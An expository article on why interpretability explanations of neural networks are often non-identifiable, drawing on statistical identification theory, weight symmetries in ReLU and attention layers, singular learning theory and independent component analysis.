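# Non-identifiability of mechanisms as a limit on interpretability claims

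## What it means for a mechanism to be identifiable

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Many of its findings are claims about which component implements a particular behaviour that researchers can test on a set of inputs. The component might be a single unit of the network or a few dozen parts working together. A much-studied example of such a behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI), where a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

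A mechanism is identifiable when exactly one candidate explanation meets criteria that the researcher set beforehand. These criteria specify what kind of part can count as an answer, which measurements on the network are relevant, and how closely an answer must match them. If two candidates meet the criteria but give conflicting accounts of what happens inside the network, the mechanism is non-identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states this condition formally. It defines an interpretability task as a distribution over queries (such as "what would the output be if this activation were zero?"), a set of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable when a single explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from symmetries that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on both the question and the network,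 so the same network can have a unique answer to one question and thousands of answers to another.

Calling part of a model a "component" assumes that the behaviour is organised at that level. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat their choice of what to study as a hypothesis, because they tend to assume the right level is whichever one gave their method promising results. The paper cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which neuroscientists could still read task information from the population of cells after leaving out the individually selective neurons.

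### The parts of a network and the experiments on them

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function; the result on a given input is the neuron's activation. Most current language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector of numbers for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, so that in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly shortened, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

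$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k).$$

Here $h_0$ represents the input tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's block of neurons. Attention heads move information between token positions, while the block of neurons processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next. On the IOI task, a researcher can measure the behaviour as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

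Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. The heads in layer 5 work on whatever layers 1 to 4 have added, so a change to an early term changes the later ones too. The sum alone therefore does not justify crediting each component with its own share of the output.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network's normal activity is removed. Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what changes. The choice of replacement can decide the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that using zeros and using values resampled from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. In activation patching,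 a finer tool, a researcher runs the model on the Mary sentence and on a variant with other names, copies one head's activation from the variant run into the original run, and measures how far the preference for "Mary" falls.

Suppose that intervening on an attention head greatly reduces a model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The same drop could occur if the head copied "Mary", suppressed "John", or only supplied a signal that some later head needs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a result supports a claim about this intervention on these prompts, but does not yet uniquely identify the mechanism. Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. Later components may also offset part of an intervention, which researchers call self-repair.

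### Identifiability in statistics

Econometricians studied this kind of problem long before language models existed. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and then from that distribution to the structural equations that describe economic behaviour. Identification concerns the second step, or what someone could learn about the structural equations if they already knew the distribution exactly.

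*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) developed a general theory of identification for models with a finite number of parameters. Two parameter values $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, meaning $f(y,\alpha) = f(y,\alpha')$ for every possible $y$. A parameter value is identifiable if no other value is observationally equivalent to it. So a model's parameters are identifiable when different values always give different distributions.

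An experimenter wants to find $a$ and $b$ in the model $y = abx$ by choosing values of $x$ and measuring $y$, with a little random noise in each measurement. If $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, then $y = 6x$ plus noise. The same is true if $a = 1$ and $b = 6$, or at any other point on the curve $ab = 6$, including $(600, 0.01)$. All these settings give the same distribution of $y$ at every $x$, so the data can determine the product $ab$ but not $a$ or $b$ individually.

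Rothenberg's main theorem gives a way to detect this without guessing at the curve. Under regularity conditions, a parameter value is locally identifiable, meaning that no equivalent value lies close to it, if and only if the information matrix is nonsingular there. The information matrix measures how strongly the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. For $y = abx$ with noise of known variance it is a constant times

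$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $a^2b^2 - (ab)^2 = 0$. The matrix is singular because a small step along the curve, with $a$ rising and $b$ falling in proportion, has no effect on the data. Global identifiability is more demanding, since it also rules out equivalent values far away. In $y = a^2x$ the data leave only 3 and −3 as candidates if the truth is 3. That is local identifiability without global identifiability.

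The curve $ab = 6$ is an equivalence class, a set of answers that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. The experimenter can still determine the product $ab$, even without identifying $a$ and $b$. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, works with a differential equation of the same form, in which two rates $p$ and $q$ appear only as a product, and recommends rewriting such models in terms of the combinations that can be determined from data. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability. They call the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure an "estimand", and say it is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it takes the same value throughout a class and different values in different classes. The product $ab$ meets this definition. Some narrower questions about the class $ab = 6$ can also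 be answered. For example, $a$ and $b$ have the same sign everywhere on the curve. But whether $a$ is larger than $b$ depends on the point, and no measurement of $x$ and $y$ will settle it.

An explanation can also be unique without being true, because one explanation can be the unique best even when every admissible one is poor. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, distinguish uniqueness from correspondence to reality and from interpretability, and warn that a correctly identified model need not match the underlying structure.

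### Identifying weights and identifying explanations

The model $y = abx$ is also a very small neural network with one input, one linear neuron and one output. Its function does not determine its weights, because $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ both give $y = 6x$. But an interpretability researcher can usually read the weights from a file and see that $a = 2$ and $b = 3$.

Even when a network is fully known, more than one explanation can fit it. Consider a network whose input $x$ is either 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons each copy the input, so $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x$, and the output is $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2)$. We cannot say which neuron carries the input to the output, because a circuit that keeps only $h_1$ reproduces the network perfectly, and so does a circuit that keeps only $h_2$. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for simplicity does not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*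 makes the same point with its own minimal example: when a symmetry of the model exchanges two explanations, no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

The algorithm a network runs can be ambiguous, as well as its location. The exclusive-or function, XOR, outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "at least one, and not both", or as "the left without the right, or the right without the left". These algorithms have identical outputs but different intermediate steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network can settle which one it runs. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from Rothenberg's work in statistics and asked whether exactly one explanation of a trained network meets fixed standards of validity. For a small XOR network, a great many explanations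 did.

Two different explanations of a network can both be right, for example when one describes its overall strategy and the other describes its individual neurons. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they share the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network but posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The problem also occurs in networks that were not built to study it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* took groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

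Interpretability therefore has to identify explanations, and identifying weights is only partly relevant to that problem. A proof that a network's function determines its weights would not settle which explanation of the two-neuron network is correct, because its weights are already known. Such a proof would matter for a claim about many networks at once, such as "models trained on this task solve it in this way", because networks with the same outputs but different weights might compute those outputs differently.

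Identifiability also matters for how researchers name the parts of a model. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in a transformer singles out the individual axes of the residual stream, so rotating those axes preserves the computation if the surrounding weights change to match. A claim that the 412th coordinate of the stream represents plural nouns therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. A claim about a neuron is less arbitrary because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

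Conversely, networks with different weights may have the same explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm for detecting when two models share an explanation, without first interpreting either one.

### Symmetry, degeneracy and redundancy

Three properties of networks produce these ambiguities, and people often confuse them. A symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same. For example, halving the weight into a linear neuron and doubling the weight out of it turns $(2,3)$ into $(1,6)$ without changing the function. Degeneracy means that many weight settings, beyond those related by the obvious symmetries, give the same or nearly the same function. If the weight out of a neuron is zero, for instance, the weights into it can take any values without affecting the function. Redundancy means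 that one network has several parts that can each support the same behaviour, like the two copying neurons.

Symmetry and degeneracy are properties of sets of weight settings. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) describes the corresponding situation in models of cell biology, where a parameter that the model's structure leaves undetermined implies a surface in parameter space on which the output stays constant. Unobserved internal variables may still change across that surface. A researcher with one trained network has only one point on such a surface, and redundancy is a property of that point.

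If the second neuron in the two-neuron network has weight $w$, the output is $y = \min(1, h_1 + wh_2)$. The network is degenerate because every $w \geq 0$ gives the same function on inputs of 0 and 1. It contains two sufficient circuits at $w = 1$ but only one at $w = 0$, where the second neuron no longer affects the output. The function therefore does not determine even how many mechanisms the network contains, so a researcher has to examine the particular network.

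Redundancy is mainly a problem for causal methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the resulting ambiguity overdetermination and contrasts it with underspecification, in which many predictive accounts fit the same recorded activity because the records constrain them too little. Underspecification calls for narrowing the set of admissible explanations, while overdetermination calls for more thorough interventions.

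### More data and different data

In the $y = abx$ experiment, suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and that every measurement uses $x = 1$. The standard error of the estimate of $ab$ is 0.1 after 100 measurements and 0.01 after 10,000. More data reduce this estimation noise, but $(a,b) = (2,3)$ and $(a,b) = (1,6)$ fit equally well no matter how large the sample is. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) state that unidentified parameters cannot be consistently estimated, meaning that no procedure is guaranteed to converge to the true value as the sample grows.

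Wieland and colleagues call a failure to identify a parameter structural non-identifiability if more measurements of the same quantities cannot fix it, and practical non-identifiability if they can. To tell the two apart, they hold one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the error of the best fit. For $a$ in the example, the plot is a flat line because adjusting $b$ can always offset a change in $a$. For a practically non-identifiable parameter, the curve rises too little on at least one side to bound the parameter.

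Resolving a structural failure requires a different kind of measurement. If the experimenter can record the intermediate value $ax$, they can calculate both $a$ and $b$. Interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to do this because they can record or overwrite any activation. In the two-neuron network, ablating either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, and repeating the experiment on more inputs adds no information. Ablating both forces the output to 0 and reveals the redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice, in which either hemisphere could evidently maintain a movement plan. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a motor planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement.

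The joint ablation still does not determine which of the two neurons is the mechanism. If only single neurons are admissible answers, the two remain tied, but if "either neuron suffices" is also admissible, it fits the results better than both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes that richer queries can only shrink the set of perfectly fitting explanations, while admitting more explanations can only enlarge it. In a large model, where redundant pathways may depend on context, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

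The two failures are easy to confuse in practice. A circuit search that returns different heads on different samples of prompts may just need more prompts, in which case the results will converge as the sample grows. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a search procedure with a fixed tie-breaking rule could return $h_1$ in the two-neuron network on every sample even though $h_2$ fits equally well.

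## Proofs about weights and what a network's function fixes

As with $y = abx$, some changes to a network's weights don't affect any output. Mathematicians have listed these changes for several kinds of layer, and for some architectures they have proved that no others exist. Their results help to separate claims about what a network computes from claims about the particular weights used to compute it.

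### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons that use the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$:

$$y = 3\max(0,\,2x) + 5\max(0,\,1-x).$$

At $x = 0.5$ the two activations are 1 and 0.5, and the output is $3 + 2.5 = 5.5$. Swapping the neurons, together with the weights attached to them, changes only the order of the terms in the sum. A layer of $m$ hidden neurons has $m!$ such orderings. For a layer of 3,072 neurons, a normal size in a small language model, $m!$ has more than 9,000 digits.

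ReLU neurons can also be rescaled, because $\max(0,cz) = c\max(0,z)$ whenever $c > 0$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. With $c = 10$, the first term becomes $0.3\max(0,20x)$. At $x = 0.5$, the neuron's activation is 10 instead of 1, but it still contributes 3 to the output, and it still switches on at $x = 0$. The scale has to be positive, since $\max(0,-z)$ is not $-\max(0,z)$.

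Other nonlinear functions allow different changes. A tanh neuron can't be rescaled, but because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights can be flipped together. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, allows neither change. In the blocks of Llama-style models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, only one of which has passed through a nonlinear gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the ungated number can be rescaled freely if the outgoing weights compensate.

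### Symmetries of an attention head

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much weight each token position gives to every other. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a short vector from each position, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes the weighted average of those vectors into the residual stream. If $X$ has one row per token and $A$ holds the attention weights, the head adds

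$$A\,X\,W_V W_O$$

to the stream. Only the product $W_V W_O$ matters, so for any invertible matrix $G$ the pair $W_V G$ and $G^{-1}W_O$ gives the same head.

Suppose a head's value vectors have two coordinates and one of them is $(3,1)$. The head writes $3o_1 + o_2$, where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the rows of $W_O$. Inserting

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the value vector into $(3,4)$ and the rows of the output matrix into $o_1 - o_2$ and $o_2$. The head now writes $3(o_1 - o_2) + 4o_2$, which is $3o_1 + o_2$ again. The second coordinate has gone from 1 to 4 without any effect outside the head.

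Queries and keys have the same freedom in a plain attention layer, because the score between two positions depends only on the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that these insertions and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of such a layer. The theorem assumes that every matrix has full rank and that no two heads share the same query-key product.

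The second condition rules out a real ambiguity. If two heads attend identically, no amount of input-output data can determine how much each contributes to their combined output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) observes that one can split a head into two that attend in the same way, with one writing 30% of the original output and the other 70%. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) merges all heads that share a score matrix into one and proves that the function determines only this merged form.

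In a model whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, a head of width 128 has $4 \times 768 \times 128 = 393{,}216$ weights. The two inserted matrices contain $2 \times 128^2 = 32{,}768$ numbers, so about 8% of the head's weights are redundant. In a single head of width 768, half the weights would be redundant. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) likewise argues that dividing attention among several heads makes more of the parameters identifiable, about 90% in some plain multi-head networks.

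Transformers also need some way to represent word order, and the choice affects the query-key symmetry. The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to the input at each position. Tran and colleagues show that this changes nothing, because it only shifts the layer's input. Many current models use rotary encoding (RoPE) instead. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. A rotation $R_{m-n}$ now stands between the two matrices:

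$$\text{score}(m,n) = x_m W_Q\, R_{m-n}\, W_K^\top x_n^\top.$$

A matrix inserted between queries and keys cancels only if it commutes with the rotary position matrix $R_{m-n}$. Such matrices rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately, so for a head of width 128 they have 128 free parameters, compared with 16,384 in plain attention. Tran and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, there are no other query-key symmetries. The rotation does not affect the freedom between values and outputs.

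Even the scale that a network's function leaves unfixed can mislead a researcher. Multiplying a head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves every attention score unchanged, but the gradient with respect to the query weights shrinks tenfold and the gradient with respect to the key weights grows tenfold. *Same Function, Different Gradients* concludes that rankings of heads by gradient size can differ between two copies of a model that compute the same function.

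### Rotating the residual stream

Whether the residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's function depends on how the model normalises the stream before each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotation doesn't change this value, which is 3.54 for both $(3,4)$ and its rotated version $(5,0)$. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which turns these vectors into $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.5, -2.5)$. The results have different lengths, so they are no longer rotations of each other. Tran and colleagues note that the symmetry holds strictly only in RMSNorm networks, and that LayerNorm networks must be rewritten first.

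The change must be a rotation or a reflection, since stretching one direction would alter the root mean square. It must also apply to the whole stream, with a matching change to every matrix that reads from or writes to it.

### When the function determines the weights

Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which the obvious symmetries are the only ones. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights up to the order and signs of the neurons. A network is irreducible if no neuron has zero outgoing weight, no neuron is constant, and no two neurons compute the same function up to sign. The last condition excludes cases like $2\tanh(x) + 3\tanh(x)$, where only the sum $2 + 3$ affects the output. Fefferman gave conditions for uniqueness in deeper tanh networks in 1994.

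ReLU networks are harder because a ReLU neuron can output zero over a whole region of inputs. Consider a second-layer neuron with incoming weights −2 and −3 and bias −1. The activations it receives are never negative, so it always outputs zero, and changing −2 to −7 has no effect on the network's function even if the neuron's outgoing weight is large. Researchers use the term hidden symmetry for changes like this that preserve the function but go beyond reordering and rescaling neurons.

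Several groups have proved that some ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries. Phuong and Lampert proved this in 2020 for architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer. They compared each network only with other "generic" ones, which excludes a negligible set of special cases. Also in 2020, Rolnick and Kording showed how to reconstruct weights from the boundaries where a network's slope changes, since each boundary marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick built on that method to prove that weight settings without hidden symmetries exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input.

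Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove the most general result so far in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. They show that every architecture with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weight settings, meaning a region with volume rather than isolated points. The number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one free scale. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters, including biases, so its function can vary in seven independent ways.

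"Most" in that title refers to architectures. An open set can be a small part of weight space, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training ends inside it. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are in randomly initialised networks. The probability that a network had none fell towards 0 as they added layers, and rose towards 1 as they increased the width and the input dimension. This result is discouraging for deep, narrow networks, but it is only weak evidence about trained ones.

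Removing every superfluous neuron is enough in Sussmann's theorem, but not for all ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of ReLU networks whose functions no smaller version of the architecture could compute, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond the free scales, without changing any output.

### Proofs for attention networks

The theory for transformers is much younger. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) still listed the identifiability of deep attention networks with a softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, as an open problem. In October, Konda (2026) solved a version of it in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, for networks with one head per layer, no skip connections, no blocks of neurons and no mask to hide later tokens. Konda first removes the symmetries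 by multiplying matrices together, which leaves a single score matrix $M_i$ for each layer, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, and one combined value map $L$ for the whole network. If $L$ is not zero and no $M_i$ is antisymmetric ($M^\top = -M$), the network's function determines all of these matrices exactly.

The proof feeds in tokens that are nearly identical. Take two tokens $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$, with $\varepsilon$ small. One softmax layer moves their average by

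$$\varepsilon^2 z\,(m^\top M z)$$

to leading order, which reveals $M$. It also shrinks the difference between the tokens from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer therefore moves the average by an amount of order $\varepsilon^6$, and the third by one of order $\varepsilon^{18}$. Because the layers appear at separate orders, one can recover the first, subtract its effect exactly, and go on to the next.

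With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, those effects are around $10^{-2}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-18}$, and standard double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits. Konda states that the proof gives exact identification but not a numerically stable way to recover the weights. In statistical terms, the deeper layers are structurally identifiable but may not be practically identifiable.

Konda also describes exceptions in which later layers have no effect. With two tokens, an antisymmetric score matrix in the second layer can make both tokens identical. Any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the third layer's score matrix can be anything, including zero, without changing the network's output. A skip connection would carry the difference between the tokens past the layer, so this failure is specific to the simplified architecture. Still, it shows that a safety argument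 based on behaviour alone can leave an internal property completely undetermined.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that finitely many well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the function of a network with several multi-head attention layers, again without blocks of neurons or LayerNorm. No comparable theorem about weights exists for complete transformers. Tran and colleagues know of no work that characterises all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. This gap is also an obstacle to aligning two trained networks before comparing them.

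### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

The theorems above treat special weight settings as exceptions. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is about those settings, because there may be far more ways to be near them than near other settings.

Consider the two-weight network $y = w_1 w_2 x$ from before, and suppose the correct output is always 0. If $x^2$ averages 1, the mean squared error is

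$$K(w) = w_1^2 w_2^2.$$

The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form a cross made of the two axes. The scaling symmetry doesn't account for all of this degeneracy. The points $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are both on the cross, but no rescaling turns one into the other, because multiplying a zero weight by $c$ leaves it at zero.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much room there is around the solutions. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings with error below $\varepsilon$. In the form that Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use, the definition is

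$$\lambda = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \varepsilon \frac{d}{d\varepsilon} \log V(\varepsilon).$$

If $V$ behaves like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, this picks out the exponent. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly as the standard gets stricter.

For a regular model with two parameters, such as $K = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region where $K < \varepsilon$ is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$.

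For the cross, restrict both weights to lie between −1 and 1. The region is then the set of points with $|w_1 w_2| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the quarter where both weights are positive, every point with $w_1 < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ qualifies, which contributes an area of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For larger $w_1$, the other weight has to stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/w_1$, and integrating that from $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to 1 contributes $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\cdot\tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Four such quarters give

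$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac12 \ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right), \qquad \varepsilon\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon) = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2 + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The last term vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the cross has an area of 0.224, about 700 times the disc's area of 0.0003.

All second derivatives of $K$ are zero at the centre of the cross, so counting flat directions would wrongly give zero effective parameters, whereas $\lambda = \tfrac12$ corresponds to one. The two methods agree in simple cases. If $N_{\text{free}}$ of the $N$ parameters have no effect and the rest contribute quadratically, then $\lambda = (N - N_{\text{free}})/2$. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues treat $2\lambda$ as an effective parameter count.

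A Bayesian learner that assigns some prior probability to every weight setting will, with enough data, favour solutions with a low $\lambda$, because more of that probability lies near them. That ordinary training also favours these solutions is a further assumption. If it does, trained networks will tend to end up where the function they compute constrains their weights least.

### Using degeneracy to find units of analysis

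In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a method based on this problem. They reasoned that if many of a network's parameters don't affect what it computes, a description that ignores those parameters should make the network's structure easier to see. They first adapted the theory. Two networks can have the same average error and still disagree on individual inputs, so the paper replaces the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained original. It also measures $\lambda$ at a chosen $\varepsilon$ instead of in the limit, so that small differences count as noise. How to choose $\varepsilon$ is an open problem.

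They then identified three internal sources of degeneracy:

- The activations in a layer are linearly dependent. If $h_3 = h_1 + h_2$ on every input in the dataset, one can add any amount to a later neuron's weights from $h_1$ and $h_2$ and subtract it from the weight on $h_3$.
- The gradients that reach a layer from the output are linearly dependent, so some changes in the layer never reach the output, at least to first order.
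- Two ReLU neurons fire on exactly the same inputs. Between them they then act like a linear map, and one can mix their weights.

For a simplified ReLU network, they show that removing the first and third kinds makes the description sparser, with at least one pair of units in neighbouring layers no longer interacting for each parameter saved. All of this depends on the dataset, though. Neurons that always fire together on the training data may not do so on new inputs, and mixing them would then change the network's output.

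Parameter decomposition extends the idea by looking for units in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's full list of weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. They train the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, removing the component for that fact should not affect inputs that don't use it. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error.

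Later versions used components that required less compute and tested them with random ablations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended one version to transformers and found components for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

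The 2026 method counts components as unnecessary only if they can be ablated in any combination, not just all together. Bushnaq and colleagues explain this strict standard with a fake decomposition that invents a separate component for each training example and marks only that component as necessary for that example. The decomposition reproduces every output perfectly but reveals nothing about the network. It fails the test because the supposedly unnecessary components interfere when some of them are switched on.

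Most of the components found in attention layers were spread over several heads. One pair of components produced, in several heads of the same layer, attention to the previous few tokens, and removing its query half greatly reduced that attention. A study that could identify only whole heads would have split this mechanism into pieces.

In practice, however, the decomposition is not unique. The researchers ran the method again from different random seeds and matched each component to its closest counterpart. The average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical and untrained components score 0.01. The number of active components was much steadier, between 6,500 and 7,000 by one count, even when the researchers allowed the method eight times as many. They suspect there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. The fit is also imperfect, since a deliberate search could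 still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary components whose ablation wrecks the model's output. The disagreement between seeds may therefore come partly from imperfect training and partly from real non-identifiability, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Which claims depend on an arbitrary choice

One can test an interpretability claim by applying each symmetry to the network and checking whether the claim is still true. "The second coordinate of this head's value vector tracks plural nouns" fails this test, because the right $G$ can put almost any mixture of the head's information into that coordinate. The earlier claim about the 412th coordinate of the residual stream fails in the same way in a model with RMSNorm.

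Both claims have versions that remain true. The product $W_V W_O$ determines which directions of the stream a head reads from and writes to, and it is the same for every choice of $G$. A researcher can also define a direction from data, such as the average activation on plural nouns minus the average on singular ones. If the stream rotates, that direction rotates with it, and its angle to any other direction defined this way stays the same. With rotary encoding, even a single pair of query coordinates is meaningful, up to rotation and scale within the pair.

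Claims about individual neurons are less ambiguous. Reordering may turn "neuron 7 fires on French text" into "neuron 12 fires on French text", but the same unit still does the same thing. A ReLU neuron's scale is arbitrary, however, so rescaling can change whether "neuron 7 fires more strongly than neuron 9" is true. Comparing the neurons' contributions, meaning activation times outgoing weight, does make sense because rescaling leaves them unchanged. In the earlier example, the contribution was 3 both before and after the rescaling.

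The nonlinearity prevents neurons from being mixed freely without changing the network's function. A ReLU puts a kink in that function where its neuron switches on, and mixing the neurons would move the kinks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this to compare different networks. If a linear map plus a shift converts one network's values into the other's at two neighbouring layers, then every neuron whose kink affects the task must have a partner in the other network that matches it up to scale. For example, if the task needs at least 60 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 60 have partners. The theorem assumes the linear match, and whether training produces one is a separate question about representations.

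## Proofs about representations and when features can be recovered

A representation is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input. Interpretability researchers often suppose that this vector mixes simpler hidden variables, such as the language of a text and its tone, and that they can recover the variables from the vectors. Having the weights isn't enough, because nothing in the weights labels the variables. Statisticians have long studied the same problem with recorded signals in place of activations.

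### The rotation problem

Suppose that $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. On a scatter plot the data form a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives $t_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $t_2 = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. These are also independent standard Gaussians, so no amount of data can reveal which pair came first. Yet the two accounts disagree about individual points. The point with $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ has $t_1 = 1.41$ and $t_2 = 0$, so both variables are active in one account and only one in the other.

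If the variables are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and its edges show the directions of the axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this. When the observations are $x = As$, with $A$ an invertible matrix and the $s_i$ independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine the $s_i$ up to order, sign and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the proof to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

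### Nonlinear mixing

Non-Gaussian variables no longer help if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem then has infinitely many solutions. Their argument extends a construction by Darmois. For example, suppose we measure people's height and weight, then replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and height counts as an independent component. If we instead replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight, weight counts as a component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) calls this absurd, since any observed variable could count as one of the hidden causes.

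Machine learning researchers ran into the problem again when trying to learn "disentangled" representations, in which changing one underlying factor of an image, such as an object's colour, changes only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any set of independent factors has infinitely many completely entangled alternatives with the same distribution. To build one from two independent uniform variables, convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point $(0.9, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.82, 0.82)$, and $(0.1, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.18, 0.18)$. Changing only the first original variable changes both new ones, but the new variables are still independent and uniform.

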